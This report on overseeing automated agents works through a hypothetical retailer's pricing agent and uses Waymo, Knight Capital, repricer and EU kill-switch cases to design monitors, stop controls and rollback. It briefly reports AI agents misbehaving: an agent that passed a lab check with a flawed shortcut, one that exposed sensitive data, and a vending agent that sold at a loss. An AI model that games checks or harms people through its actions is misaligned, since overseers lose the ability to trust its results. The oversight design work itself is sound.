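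Waymo's median connection delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad, where about half of its remote assistants work. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters if someone is steering it remotely. Waymo says its assistants respond to requests from the car rather than steer it, that the car's software can reject their advice, and that they don't watch the car continuously. Tesla lets staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no study or federal standard sets a limit on delay for remote advice.

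A quarter-second delay doesn't matter to the retailer, whose delays come from the queue and from the time people need to think. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a shared pool of assistants much like the one that would help the retailer. After answering one car, an assistant returns to the pool, and the system sends each request to someone certified to handle it. According to the letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. The retailer could copy this by letting its agent withdraw a question when new data answers it.

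Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported in March 2026 that Senator Markey had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was working on legislation. Markey's own report describes an industry with no federal standards for remote assistance.

### When every agent asks at once

The queue formula assumes that one agent's request doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption failed during a power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

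Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area that day. Some lights went dark around noon but caused little trouble at first. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them.

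*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the waiting affected other people. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders that took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power failure.

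SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a later hearing and said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. The retailer should check whether calls to its own emergency number go to the same eight reviewers who are busy with the queue.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) partly supports him. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and hadn't adapted them to the size of its fleet. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so even occasional requests added up.

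A surge at the retailer could look similar. Managers normally approve about 43 new prices a day for protected products. If a tax change leads the agent to propose new prices for all 300 of these products in one round, the managers suddenly have a week's work. A backlog also takes longer to clear than it would in an empty queue, because normal requests keep arriving:

time to clear a backlog = work in the backlog ÷ (1 − usual load)

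An overseer who is usually busy half of the time needs two hours to clear an extra hour of work, but one who is busy 90% of the time needs ten hours. A team that looks efficient on a normal day may therefore have almost no spare capacity when problems increase.

Hiring enough staff for the worst day is expensive, so when many requests raise the same question, it is better to answer it once. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out so that fewer cars need to ask. The retailer could let a manager approve one rule for the tax change, then check the few products where the rule gives an odd result. San Francisco wants the regulator to require emergency plans and exercises that grow with a company's fleet. The retailer could run such an exercise by sending its reviewers 300 test requests in one hour and measuring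 how long the last one waits.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff need to answer correctly as well as quickly. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside came from the opposite direction and stopped, as Texas law requires. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

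The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The board is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause.

In his report, Markey asks whether a slow connection could have given the assistant outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the car had already stopped for the bus, and the bus's arms stayed out until after the car passed. The assistant was in the United States, so keeping all remote staff in the country would not have prevented the error.

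Remote assistants can also help in ways that a car can't. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### What a remote overseer needs to see

The board's account doesn't include what the assistant in Novi could see. To answer the question reliably, an assistant would need a few seconds of video from more than one angle, because a single picture might be taken between flashes of the lights, or another vehicle might block the view of the stop arm. The assistant also needs to know why the car stopped and what it will do after each answer. Here, "No" seemed only to describe the bus, but it gave the car permission to drive past children.

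The same applies to prices. When the agent asks a reviewer, "Is this rival's kettle the same model?", the reviewer should see both product pages, the time when the software collected the rival's price, and any detail that made the agent unsure. The screen should state beside the "yes" button that pressing it will make the agent cut the price from £50 to £46 in every shop. The reviewer also needs a "can't tell" button, which leaves the price alone and passes the question to someone who knows the product, so that a reviewer in a hurry doesn't have to guess.

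### When an agent should question advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That promise is easier to keep when an assistant suggests a path, because the car can detect a cyclist in the way and wait. It is harder to keep when the car requests help in telling whether a bus has its signals on, because its own sensor readings are unclear and it has less to check the answer against.

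It still has some evidence, and it can weigh that evidence against the chance of a human mistake. If an assistant gives the wrong answer equally often in both directions, a "No" changes the odds that the signals are on as follows:

odds after "No" = odds before × error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)

Suppose a car is 90% sure that the signals are on (odds of 9 to 1), and the assistant is wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the odds are 9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.18, so there is still a 16% chance that children are boarding. If the car were only 50% sure, the chance would be 2%. These figures are invented because the board doesn't say how sure the car in Austin was.

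A 16% chance of passing a loading school bus is far too high when the car could wait a minute instead. The car should ask a second person. If that person also says "No" and makes mistakes independently of the first, the chance falls to about 0.4%. Two people looking at the same blurred picture don't make independent mistakes, so the second person should get a better view.

An agent that can reject human advice may reject good advice, including an order to stop. The retailer could therefore let the agent question only advice that allows more risk. The agent would follow a reviewer's instruction to keep the old price, but if a manager approved infant formula at £1.20 instead of £12.00, the publishing system would hold the price and send it to another manager for review.

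### Safe defaults when no answer comes

A safe default is what an agent does when no human answers. Most of the companies told Markey that their vehicles will pull over or come to a controlled stop if they lose their connection. Motional may then send staff out to the car. Waymo can also move work to another centre if one goes down. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can bring in more people or make fewer cars available.

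The blackout showed that a default can be safe for one vehicle but harmful when many use it together. Dozens of cars waiting at an intersection can block ambulances. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that some of the cars were also blocking one another. Freeing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

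The comparison with pricing agents breaks down here. A car that has pulled over safely can usually stay there, but a frozen price may itself be wrong. If the supplier raises the kettle's cost from £30 to £54 and the price stays at £50, the retailer loses £4 on every kettle. If rivals then raise their own prices, more customers will buy from the retailer and the loss will grow. The retailer therefore needs different defaults for different situations:

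| Situation | Default until a person answers |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes a new price that needs approval | Keep the last approved price |
| The last approved price is now below cost | Take the product off sale |
| A promotion reaches its end date | Return to the approved normal price |
| The agent wants to email a supplier | Don't send the email |

Even these have drawbacks. A shop can't take drinking water off sale during a flood just because its price has fallen below cost, so for protected products the retailer might accept the loss and phone a manager. It could also give every approved price an expiry date, after which software prompts someone to confirm it, so that a frozen price isn't forgotten and left in place for months.

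The retailer also has to distinguish a busy reviewer from a broken connection. Its monitoring system could send the publishing system a short signal every minute. If three in a row fail to arrive, the publishing system would apply the defaults to all new changes and alert someone by phone. The defaults should be stored in the publishing system because commands to the agent, including stop commands, may not get through when the connection fails.

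### Handovers between shifts and time zones

An agent that runs overnight needs either reviewers on duty or stricter limits while no one is. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 189 if there are three shifts a day and each overlaps the next by an hour. If each reviewer works 35 hours a week, covering 189 hours takes more than five of the retailer's eight people.

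It may be cheaper to let the agent do less at night. If it reprices at 02:00, 08:00, 14:00 and 20:00, the retailer could drop the 02:00 round or restrict it to changes of 2% or less. Errors would then have less effect before the day team arrives. A grocer that has to mark down fresh food overnight might still need someone on duty.

Waymo's letter gives typical shifts of 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., each overlapping the next by an hour. Waymo's assistants have little to hand over because most requests last only seconds, and the system reassigns work when someone logs out. Pricing problems can last for days, so the retailer's reviewers need the overlap to talk. The operators Bainbridge described came in early for the same reason.

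A short written record should support the conversation. It could list open alerts with their deadlines, broken feeds, prices people have overridden, temporary changes to limits, and planned promotions. The next reviewer should accept each open alert by name, and the previous reviewer should stay responsible until then. At Citigroup, the person covering after the holiday handover escalated none of the alerts.

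Time zones can also cause errors. "Restore the price by 08:45" is ambiguous if one team is in Manchester and the other in Manila, so the software should store the deadline in one standard time and show each reviewer the local equivalent. Reviewers abroad also need a calendar of the market's holidays and the phone number of someone there who is awake. Waymo trains its assistants in the Philippines on the road rules where its cars drive, but reserves its most complex emergencies for a team in the United States. The retailer could likewise let a night team abroad restore old prices, but leave new prices for protected products to managers who know local conditions, such as whether the tap water is safe.

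## Stopping an agent and reversing its errors

The cost of an error depends largely on how long it lasts, so a night team is worth having even if it can only restore old prices. The agent has to stop making the error before anyone restores a price. The retailer then has to deal with the prices that are already wrong and the orders placed at those prices.

### How loss grows with exposure time

Exposure time runs from the agent's first wrong action until it stops making the error. It consists of the time staff take to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent.

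Suppose a faulty update attaches the wrong pack size to 5% of the agent's changes, so that customers get 24 toilet rolls for the price of 12. The prices look normal and no limit blocks them. If the agent spread its 200,000 daily changes evenly over the day, the fault would add about seven wrong prices a minute. If each loses £0.50 a minute until someone corrects it, which is a little less than an error on a best-seller costs, the loss after *t* minutes is:

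loss = ½ × 7 × £0.50 × *t*² = £1.75 × *t*²

The half is there because the first wrong price has been losing money for the whole period and the latest has only just started.

| Time until staff stop and correct the error | Wrong prices | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 70 | £175 |
| 1 hour | 420 | £6,300 |
| 4 hours | 1,680 | £100,800 |

Doubling the time quadruples the loss, because twice as many prices are wrong and each has been wrong for twice as long on average. The first minute costs less than £2 and the sixtieth about £208. If staff take 40 minutes to notice, 15 to decide and 5 to stop the agent, deciding in 5 minutes instead would reduce the loss by nearly a third, to £4,375.

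The retailer's agent actually works in four rounds, which is worse because each round's wrong prices go live together. The 2,500 wrong prices in the 08:00 round would lose £1,250 a minute from the start, or £75,000 in the first hour. The retailer could avoid most of this loss by publishing the first 1,000 changes of each round and checking them before releasing the other 49,000.

### Where Knight Capital's 45 minutes went

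Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost over $460 million through a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had written new code for the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg to stop once an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. When Knight installed the new code in late July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

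At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending emails about the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, Knight's eighth server kept sending small orders for customer orders that were already complete. From 212 customer orders, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

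Staff then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they rolled back the seven servers where the new code was working correctly, returning them to an earlier version. This made matters worse because the old code on those servers also contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the switch that activated it.

The problem was noticed early in the 45 minutes, but Knight spent most of that time diagnosing it because it had no procedure for such incidents. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

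Knight's software followed fixed instructions and was not an AI agent, but the retailer's staff could easily make the same mistake of trying to diagnose the fault before stopping the system. They should stop the agent without waiting to learn what is wrong with it. An engineer who needs a running agent to find the fault can replay the recorded inputs to a copy that has no access to the shop.

### Ways to stop a pricing agent

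A retailer with only one stop button will hesitate to press it. It's better to have several controls, and to decide beforehand who may use each one without asking:

| Control | What it leaves running | Who may use it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one product group | Repricing of every other group | Any reviewer |
| Slow the rate | All repricing, with fewer new errors an hour | Any reviewer |
| Return to the last approved prices | The agent, which may overwrite them | Any reviewer for one group, the duty manager for all |
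| Withdraw permissions | The agent's calculations, which no longer reach the shop | Duty manager or engineer on call |
| Shut everything down | The shop, at its current prices | Duty manager |

These controls differ in whether they stop new errors, correct old ones, or both. Suppose staff notice the pack-size fault after 30 minutes and need another 30 to find the cause:

| What staff do after 30 minutes | Total loss after an hour |
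|---|---|
| Nothing | £6,300 |
| Slow the agent to a tenth of its usual rate | £4,900 |
| Pause it | £4,700 |
| Pause it and restore the old prices and pack sizes | £1,600 |

A pause alone prevents only a quarter of the loss, because the 210 products already affected keep losing money. Restoring without a pause isn't safe, because the agent may repeat the error in its next change. Slowing the agent makes sense mainly when a full stop would itself cause harm, for example in the evening, when fresh food needs markdowns.

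Withdrawing permissions is the most reliable way to stop an agent that ignores a command or never receives it, because the publishing system then rejects the agent's requests. But it works only if the retailer withdraws every relevant permission. An agent that can no longer change prices may still issue vouchers or email suppliers. Shutting everything down prevents those actions too, but it may also erase the agent's working memory. Engineers need that memory to find the fault, so the shutdown procedure should save a copy first.

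A retailer that rents its agent from a developer should be able to do all of this without the developer's help. In guidance on trading algorithms, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, tells firms to keep an unconditional power to suspend outsourced software without the provider's consent.

A reviewer can justify a pause without being sure there is a fault. If half an hour without repricing costs £300 in lost margin, and acting after 30 minutes saves £4,700 when the fault is real, acting is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 300 ÷ 4,700, or about 6%. A reviewer who is 90% sure that nothing is wrong should therefore still pause the agent and restore the old prices. If managers criticise reviewers for needless pauses, the team will learn to delay pausing the agent.

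Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. Before a restart, one named manager should have to confirm that someone has found the cause of the problem, or that the agent will run under tighter limits until someone does.

The retailer also has to rehearse these controls. Engineers could create 50 products that customers can't see, corrupt their prices without telling the reviewers, and measure each part of the exposure time separately by recording when someone notices, when someone decides and when the last wrong change appears. Reviewers can practise pausing a small group on the live system every month. A full shutdown is riskier to practise, so the retailer might try it in a test copy first and then on the live system at a quiet hour. To practise restoring prices, staff can load yesterday's prices into the test copy and compare them with the records.

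### Automatic stops and what false ones cost

People need minutes to react, so a stop that has to work in seconds must be automatic. For instance, the publishing system could pause a product group when orders for ten of its products reach five times their usual rate.

Such a stop will sometimes trigger when nothing is wrong. If it catches the pack-size fault and restores the old listings within 10 minutes, when people would have taken an hour, it saves about £6,100. If faults like this occur four times a year and a needless stop costs £300, the retailer breaks even at about 80 needless stops a year, or one every four or five days. Software that tests the data every minute runs 525,600 tests a year, so the break-even rate is about one needless stop in 6,400 tests.

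The £300 figure for a needless stop may be too low, because a stop in the first hour of a clearance sale costs far more than one on a quiet night. When false stops are frequent, staff also learn to restart the agent without checking it, as doctors learn to click past drug alerts.

The retailer can limit the damage by stopping more of the agent's work when the evidence is stronger. It might pause a single product group after one odd signal, and the whole agent after two independent signals, such as a surge in orders and a rise in complaints. ESMA's briefing describes a similar range of responses for trading firms. An alert may lead a firm to stop using an algorithm for one financial instrument, market or client, to stop using it altogether, or to cancel its orders and withdraw from the market.

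### EU trading rules as a model

EU law gives trading firms duties that are specific enough to test. The main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and a retailer could adapt several of them:

| Duty of a trading firm | Possible version for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Raise a live alert within five seconds of the event | Raise an alert within a minute of a suspicious change |
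| Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Withdraw all queued price changes and hold all undispatched orders with one command |
| Disable a system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it | Pause the agent if it changes one price more than four times in a day |
| Test emergency arrangements every year | Rehearse smaller stops monthly and a shutdown yearly |

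The regulation calls the power to cancel orders "kill functionality". It also requires firms to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Without that information, a firm might have to cancel everyone's orders to stop one faulty algorithm.

Neither duty guarantees a quick end to an incident. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse trades already made, and the five-second limit on alerts does not cover how long the person who receives one takes to respond. In 2022, Citigroup's alerts appeared within six seconds, but the selling continued for almost 14 minutes.

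The rules on alerts and automatic blocks are still in use, and ESMA's February 2026 briefing, which ESMA describes as non-binding, explains how firms should apply them. Among other things, ESMA expects firms to have a check that Knight's router lacked, which adds up the small orders that come from one large order so that software caught in a loop can't exceed the original amount.

The EU later adopted a new version of the parent directive's general paragraph on resilient trading systems, along with its rules on digital resilience. Springlex's *Article 6 Amendments to Directive 2014/65/EU* reproduces the new text. The PRA's *The Technical Standards (Revocation of MiFID Org Regulation) (Consequential Amendments) Instrument 2025* (2025) amended the article on yearly self-assessment in Britain's own copy of the regulation, with effect from October 2025.

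### When the agent acts while people decide

If an alert about the pack-size fault appears at 08:05 and the reviewer decides at 08:45, an agent under live monitoring adds another 280 wrong prices in those 40 minutes. The simplest remedy is to pause the affected group as soon as a serious alert appears and let the reviewer lift the pause.

A decision can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. Suppose the reviewer decides to restore the kettle to £50 because the screen shows £46. Meanwhile, the supplier has raised the cost to £54, and the agent has correctly repriced the kettle at £70 with a manager's approval. Restoring £50 would create a new error. The publishing system should carry out the reviewer's decision only if the price is still the one the reviewer saw, and otherwise ask the reviewer to decide again.

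Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action, so the decision has to reach the system that carries out the action. Even a stop command can come too late. If the agent sent 50 price changes just before someone paused it, those changes may overwrite the old prices after staff have restored them.

Jarmak describes a solution for the related case in which a second worker takes over a task without the first being notified. Each period of authority gets a number, and the target system rejects anything with an old number. In the retailer's case, the agent might run under number 41. When a reviewer presses pause, the publishing system moves to 42 and rejects the 50 late changes, whether or not the pause has reached the agent.

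### Restoring prices

In an hour, the agent makes about 8,300 changes, and the pack-size fault makes 420 of them wrong. Reversing everything from that hour is quick but undoes nearly 19 correct changes for every wrong one. Picking out the wrong ones takes longer, and each minute costs another £210. It is usually better to reverse everything and then reapply the correct changes, unless some of those are urgent, such as a rise in cost.

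If the records show which version of the agent made each change, staff may be able to reverse only the changes made under the faulty update. They also need to check that the old prices still make sense. Knight's rollback failed because the old code no longer suited the orders it received. Similarly, a price approved last month may be below today's cost.

The approved prices that staff will restore from must be out of the agent's reach, like the log. Jarmak discusses an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its recovery data.

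Slow restoration can cost more than the fault. If staff stop the agent after an hour but take another three hours to correct the 420 products, the extra loss is 420 × £0.50 × 180 minutes, or £37,800, which is six times what the retailer lost in the first hour.

### The penny sales of December 2014

Sellers on Amazon's British site used a program called RepricerExpress to keep their prices competitive. Between 7 p.m. and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, the program cut the prices of some of their goods to as little as a penny, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes this to a self-reinforcing loop. INSEAD Knowledge's *How pricing automation is impacting e-commerce* says that the software priced each item slightly below competitors' prices and that some sellers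 lost their entire stock within the hour.

Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, found out when a competitor phoned him. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders, with some customers buying 10, 50 or 100 copies of a product. He took his shop offline immediately, but Amazon had already marked more than £30,000 of orders as dispatched, and he could not cancel those. His account comes from a Guardian report that News Sniffer archived. Another seller told Channel 4 News that he had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78.

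According to Bold (2014), RepricerExpress said it took a few more hours to restore the original prices where possible. The company also said Amazon had cancelled the vast majority of the orders and would not penalise sellers, some of whom had complained that the cancellations were damaging their ratings. ABC7 describes a fancy-dress seller who asked Amazon to cancel her orders and still received new ones for a penny each.

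A hard price floor outside the repricing software would have prevented most of this. The sellers also had too little time between a sale and its dispatch. The retailer could automatically hold an order for an hour if the price has just fallen sharply or the quantity is unusual. This would slightly delay some deliveries but give staff time to cancel mistaken sales.

Cancelling mistaken orders can cost more or less than honouring them, depending on the size of the pricing error. If 200 customers order the £50 kettle at £4.99, honouring the sales loses about £5,000, because each kettle costs the retailer £30. Cancelling the orders and sending every customer a £5 voucher costs at most £1,000 plus staff time, and loses some goodwill. The Conversation notes that some internet sellers have responded to pricing mistakes in much this way. If the mistaken price is £46, honouring the orders gives up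 only £800 and still leaves a profit on every kettle. Whether the retailer may legally cancel is a separate question of liability.

If customers paid too much, the retailer can use its records to refund the difference without waiting for complaints. Each refund should have its own number, so that if the refund software crashes halfway and restarts, it can skip the refunds it has already sent.

Staff also have to reverse whatever the agent did in response to the error. It may have ordered more stock to meet demand that existed only because the price was a penny. Staff should cancel those orders where they can, and remove the affected hours from the sales data the agent learns from.

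### Effects that nobody can undo

Some effects remain after the retailer corrects every price. Customers keep goods already shipped, and others who saw too high a price may have bought elsewhere. A rival may have matched a mistakenly low price and sold below cost too.

Leaked information is even harder to recover. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026, and no one caught it for two hours. They describe the incident only briefly and don't explain how the exposure happened or whether anyone copied the data.

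The formula for wrong prices doesn't apply when an agent exposes a whole file at once, because one person can copy it in the first minute, and closing the file later doesn't remove the copy. Stopping the agent faster reduces the number of people who might see the data but can't undo all the harm. If the retailer's agent has access to supplier contracts or customers' addresses, the retailer should rely less on stop controls and more on denying the agent permission to publish or send them.

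### Whether stopping and restoring is enough

Shutdown and rollback work best when a fault has a clear beginning and all its effects pass through one system. Some agent failures meet neither condition. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Over a month it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money. No single faulty update caused this, so there was no obvious earlier version to return to. Anthropic later got better results in its own offices with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive. But the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices and gave away a games console.

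Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional oversight doesn't give regulators suitable tools to intervene in what agents do. The retailer's staff are much closer to their agent, but a monthly review would leave them with a similar problem, because customers would have taken the goods home before the staff saw the loss.

An agent may also have passed work to others before anyone stops it. If the retailer's pricing agent has sent a supplier's agent a request to prepare a promotion, shutting down the pricing agent doesn't withdraw the request. The retailer would need a list of such requests and someone to call the supplier.

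When an agent can only change prices through one publishing system, staff can reverse most errors using stop controls and good records. These controls and records become less reliable with each permission the agent gains. Before letting the agent email suppliers or issue refunds without approval, the retailer should write down how staff would stop and reverse those actions.

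## Assigning responsibility for errors

Someone has to write those instructions, and someone has to answer for the loss if they fail. Many organisations decide who is responsible only after an incident, when the easiest person to blame is whoever was watching the screen. The retailer can decide before the agent sets its first price, although the law will also affect who pays.

### Dividing the work inside the retailer

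Each agent needs one named owner, a manager who decides whether the retailer should use it and controls the budget for overseeing it. The owner needs a deputy to cover holidays. If the owner leaves the company, the agent should lose its permission to publish prices until a new owner accepts the job in writing.

The owner shouldn't do all the other jobs too, because they pull in different directions. A manager with a sales target gains from loose limits. Reviewers who set the limits themselves may be slow to report that one is wrong. And whoever persuaded the company to buy the agent may hesitate to shut it down in front of colleagues. The retailer might divide the work like this:

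| Job | Person | May do alone | Needs someone else's agreement to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the agent | Director of pricing | Take the agent out of use | Loosen a hard limit |
| Set the limits | Risk manager outside the pricing team | Tighten any limit | Loosen a hard limit |
| Review prices | Eight reviewers | Reverse a price or pause a product group | Shut down the whole agent |
| Stop the agent | Duty manager | Shut everything down | Restart it |
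| Tell those affected | Head of customer service | Send a first notice | Offer compensation above a set amount |

A shop with a two-person pricing team can still separate the most important jobs. One person runs the agent, the other controls its limits, and either can stop the agent.

The retailer should promise its reviewers in writing that nobody will hold a pause made in good faith against them, even if nothing was wrong. A bonus tied to daily sales would undermine the promise. If reviewers pause nothing during six months in which faults occurred, they probably don't believe the promise.

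The retailer also needs a record of who knew what and when. Suppose the pack-size fault begins at 08:00 in a company where only the duty manager may pause the agent:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:05 | The alert appears |
| 08:12 | A reviewer opens it |
| 08:20 | The reviewer concludes that the prices are wrong and messages the duty manager |
| 08:45 | The duty manager reads the message, pauses the agent and restores the prices |

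If the wrong prices build up evenly, as in the earlier calculation, the fault costs about £3,500 by 08:45. It would have cost £700 if the reviewer had been able to act at 08:20, so four-fifths of the loss came from waiting for permission. Without the record, a manager might see only a 40-minute response and send the reviewer for retraining.

Software should log these times automatically, because people are bad at reconstructing them afterwards. But if managers use the log mainly to discipline staff, reviewers may learn to leave alerts unopened, since nobody can prove that they knew about an alert they never opened.

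### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators misread the state of the plant, and much of the blame fell on them rather than on the people who had designed the panel. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is.

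The remote assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus could end up in the same position if people judge the answer without asking what was on the screen.

With the retailer's daily random checks, reviewers have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing any particular error that the detector misses. If an expensive error gets through, blaming the reviewers makes no sense. The people who chose the detector's threshold and the number of checks should explain those choices, and the owner should be accountable for them.

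### When human oversight excuses a bad system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues from the evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it.

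For example, suppose the retailer bought an agent that got 2% of its prices wrong instead of 0.1%, or 4,000 a day. With the strict detector, about nine out of ten alerts would be real, and the reviewers would find more than 500 errors a day. They would look more useful than before, even though nearly 3,500 wrong prices a day would stay in the shop. The retailer should stop using the agent, but the reviewers' success could make that harder to see.

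Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then show evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public examine both before it adopts the system. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the human overseers. The retailer could apply his proposal by testing its reviewers on deliberately planted errors before launch and postponing the launch if they catch too few.

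His argument is strongest for the decisions he studied. When a government algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person can't apply to a different government, whereas someone who dislikes the price of a kettle can usually go to another shop. Someone buying drinking water in a flood is closer to the benefit applicant's position, because they may have nowhere else to buy it.

### What an overseer needs before taking responsibility

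*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, applies Elish's idea to AI agents. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether agents such as Claude Code could do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The team found the mistake only when it looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

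A pricing agent could make the same kind of error by copying one rival's price when the retailer asked it to match the average of five rivals' prices. A reviewer who checks only the final price would have no reason to object as long as that rival's price stays near the average.

Passi and Singh identify four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need to know enough about what the agent can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and intervene in time when something goes wrong. Timely intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh find that builders concentrate on intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

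Access to the records isn't enough for observation if a reviewer doesn't have time to read them. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages at 250 words a minute would take nearly half an hour, but a reviewer at the retailer has less than five minutes for each price.

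They therefore divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and those that deploy them. Builders should let users trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it, give them practical controls with clear guidance, and choose what to display according to the task and the user's expertise. Deployers should give overseers time, training and authority, and make access to incident records a condition of buying the agent.

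The fieldwork shows in detail how a correct result can conceal an error. But the laboratory was testing agents on tasks it had designed, so the cases can't show how often such errors occur in everyday use. Passi and Singh also don't test whether their recommendations reduce errors. The retailer can still use the four conditions as a check before it blames a reviewer. If the screen didn't show the fact that made a price wrong, the failure was one of observation, and the builder or the retailer has to fix it.

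### The case for one accountable person

When people share responsibility, each can blame someone else. After the financial crisis of 2008, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The UK responded with the senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

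Under this regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can take action against the manager personally, provided they can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. They can also fine the firm, as they did with Citigroup.

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly afterwards. The regulator found that Abarca hadn't done enough to make sure the supplier was ready. Using an outside supplier did not remove his responsibility, which makes the case relevant to companies that rent an AI agent.

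This regime conflicts with Elish's argument less than it may seem to. It places responsibility on a senior person who can change the budget, staffing and supplier, whereas a moral crumple zone forms around someone who can't. The manager is also judged on whether they took reasonable steps, not just on whether something went wrong.

People still disagree about the developer's responsibility. A rule that singles out a manager at the deployer can leave the developer with little reason to improve the agent's records or controls. A manager who fears personal punishment may also add approval steps that look good in an investigation but nobody has time to perform properly. Regulators have brought few cases under the regime, so its effect on managers' behavior is hard to measure.

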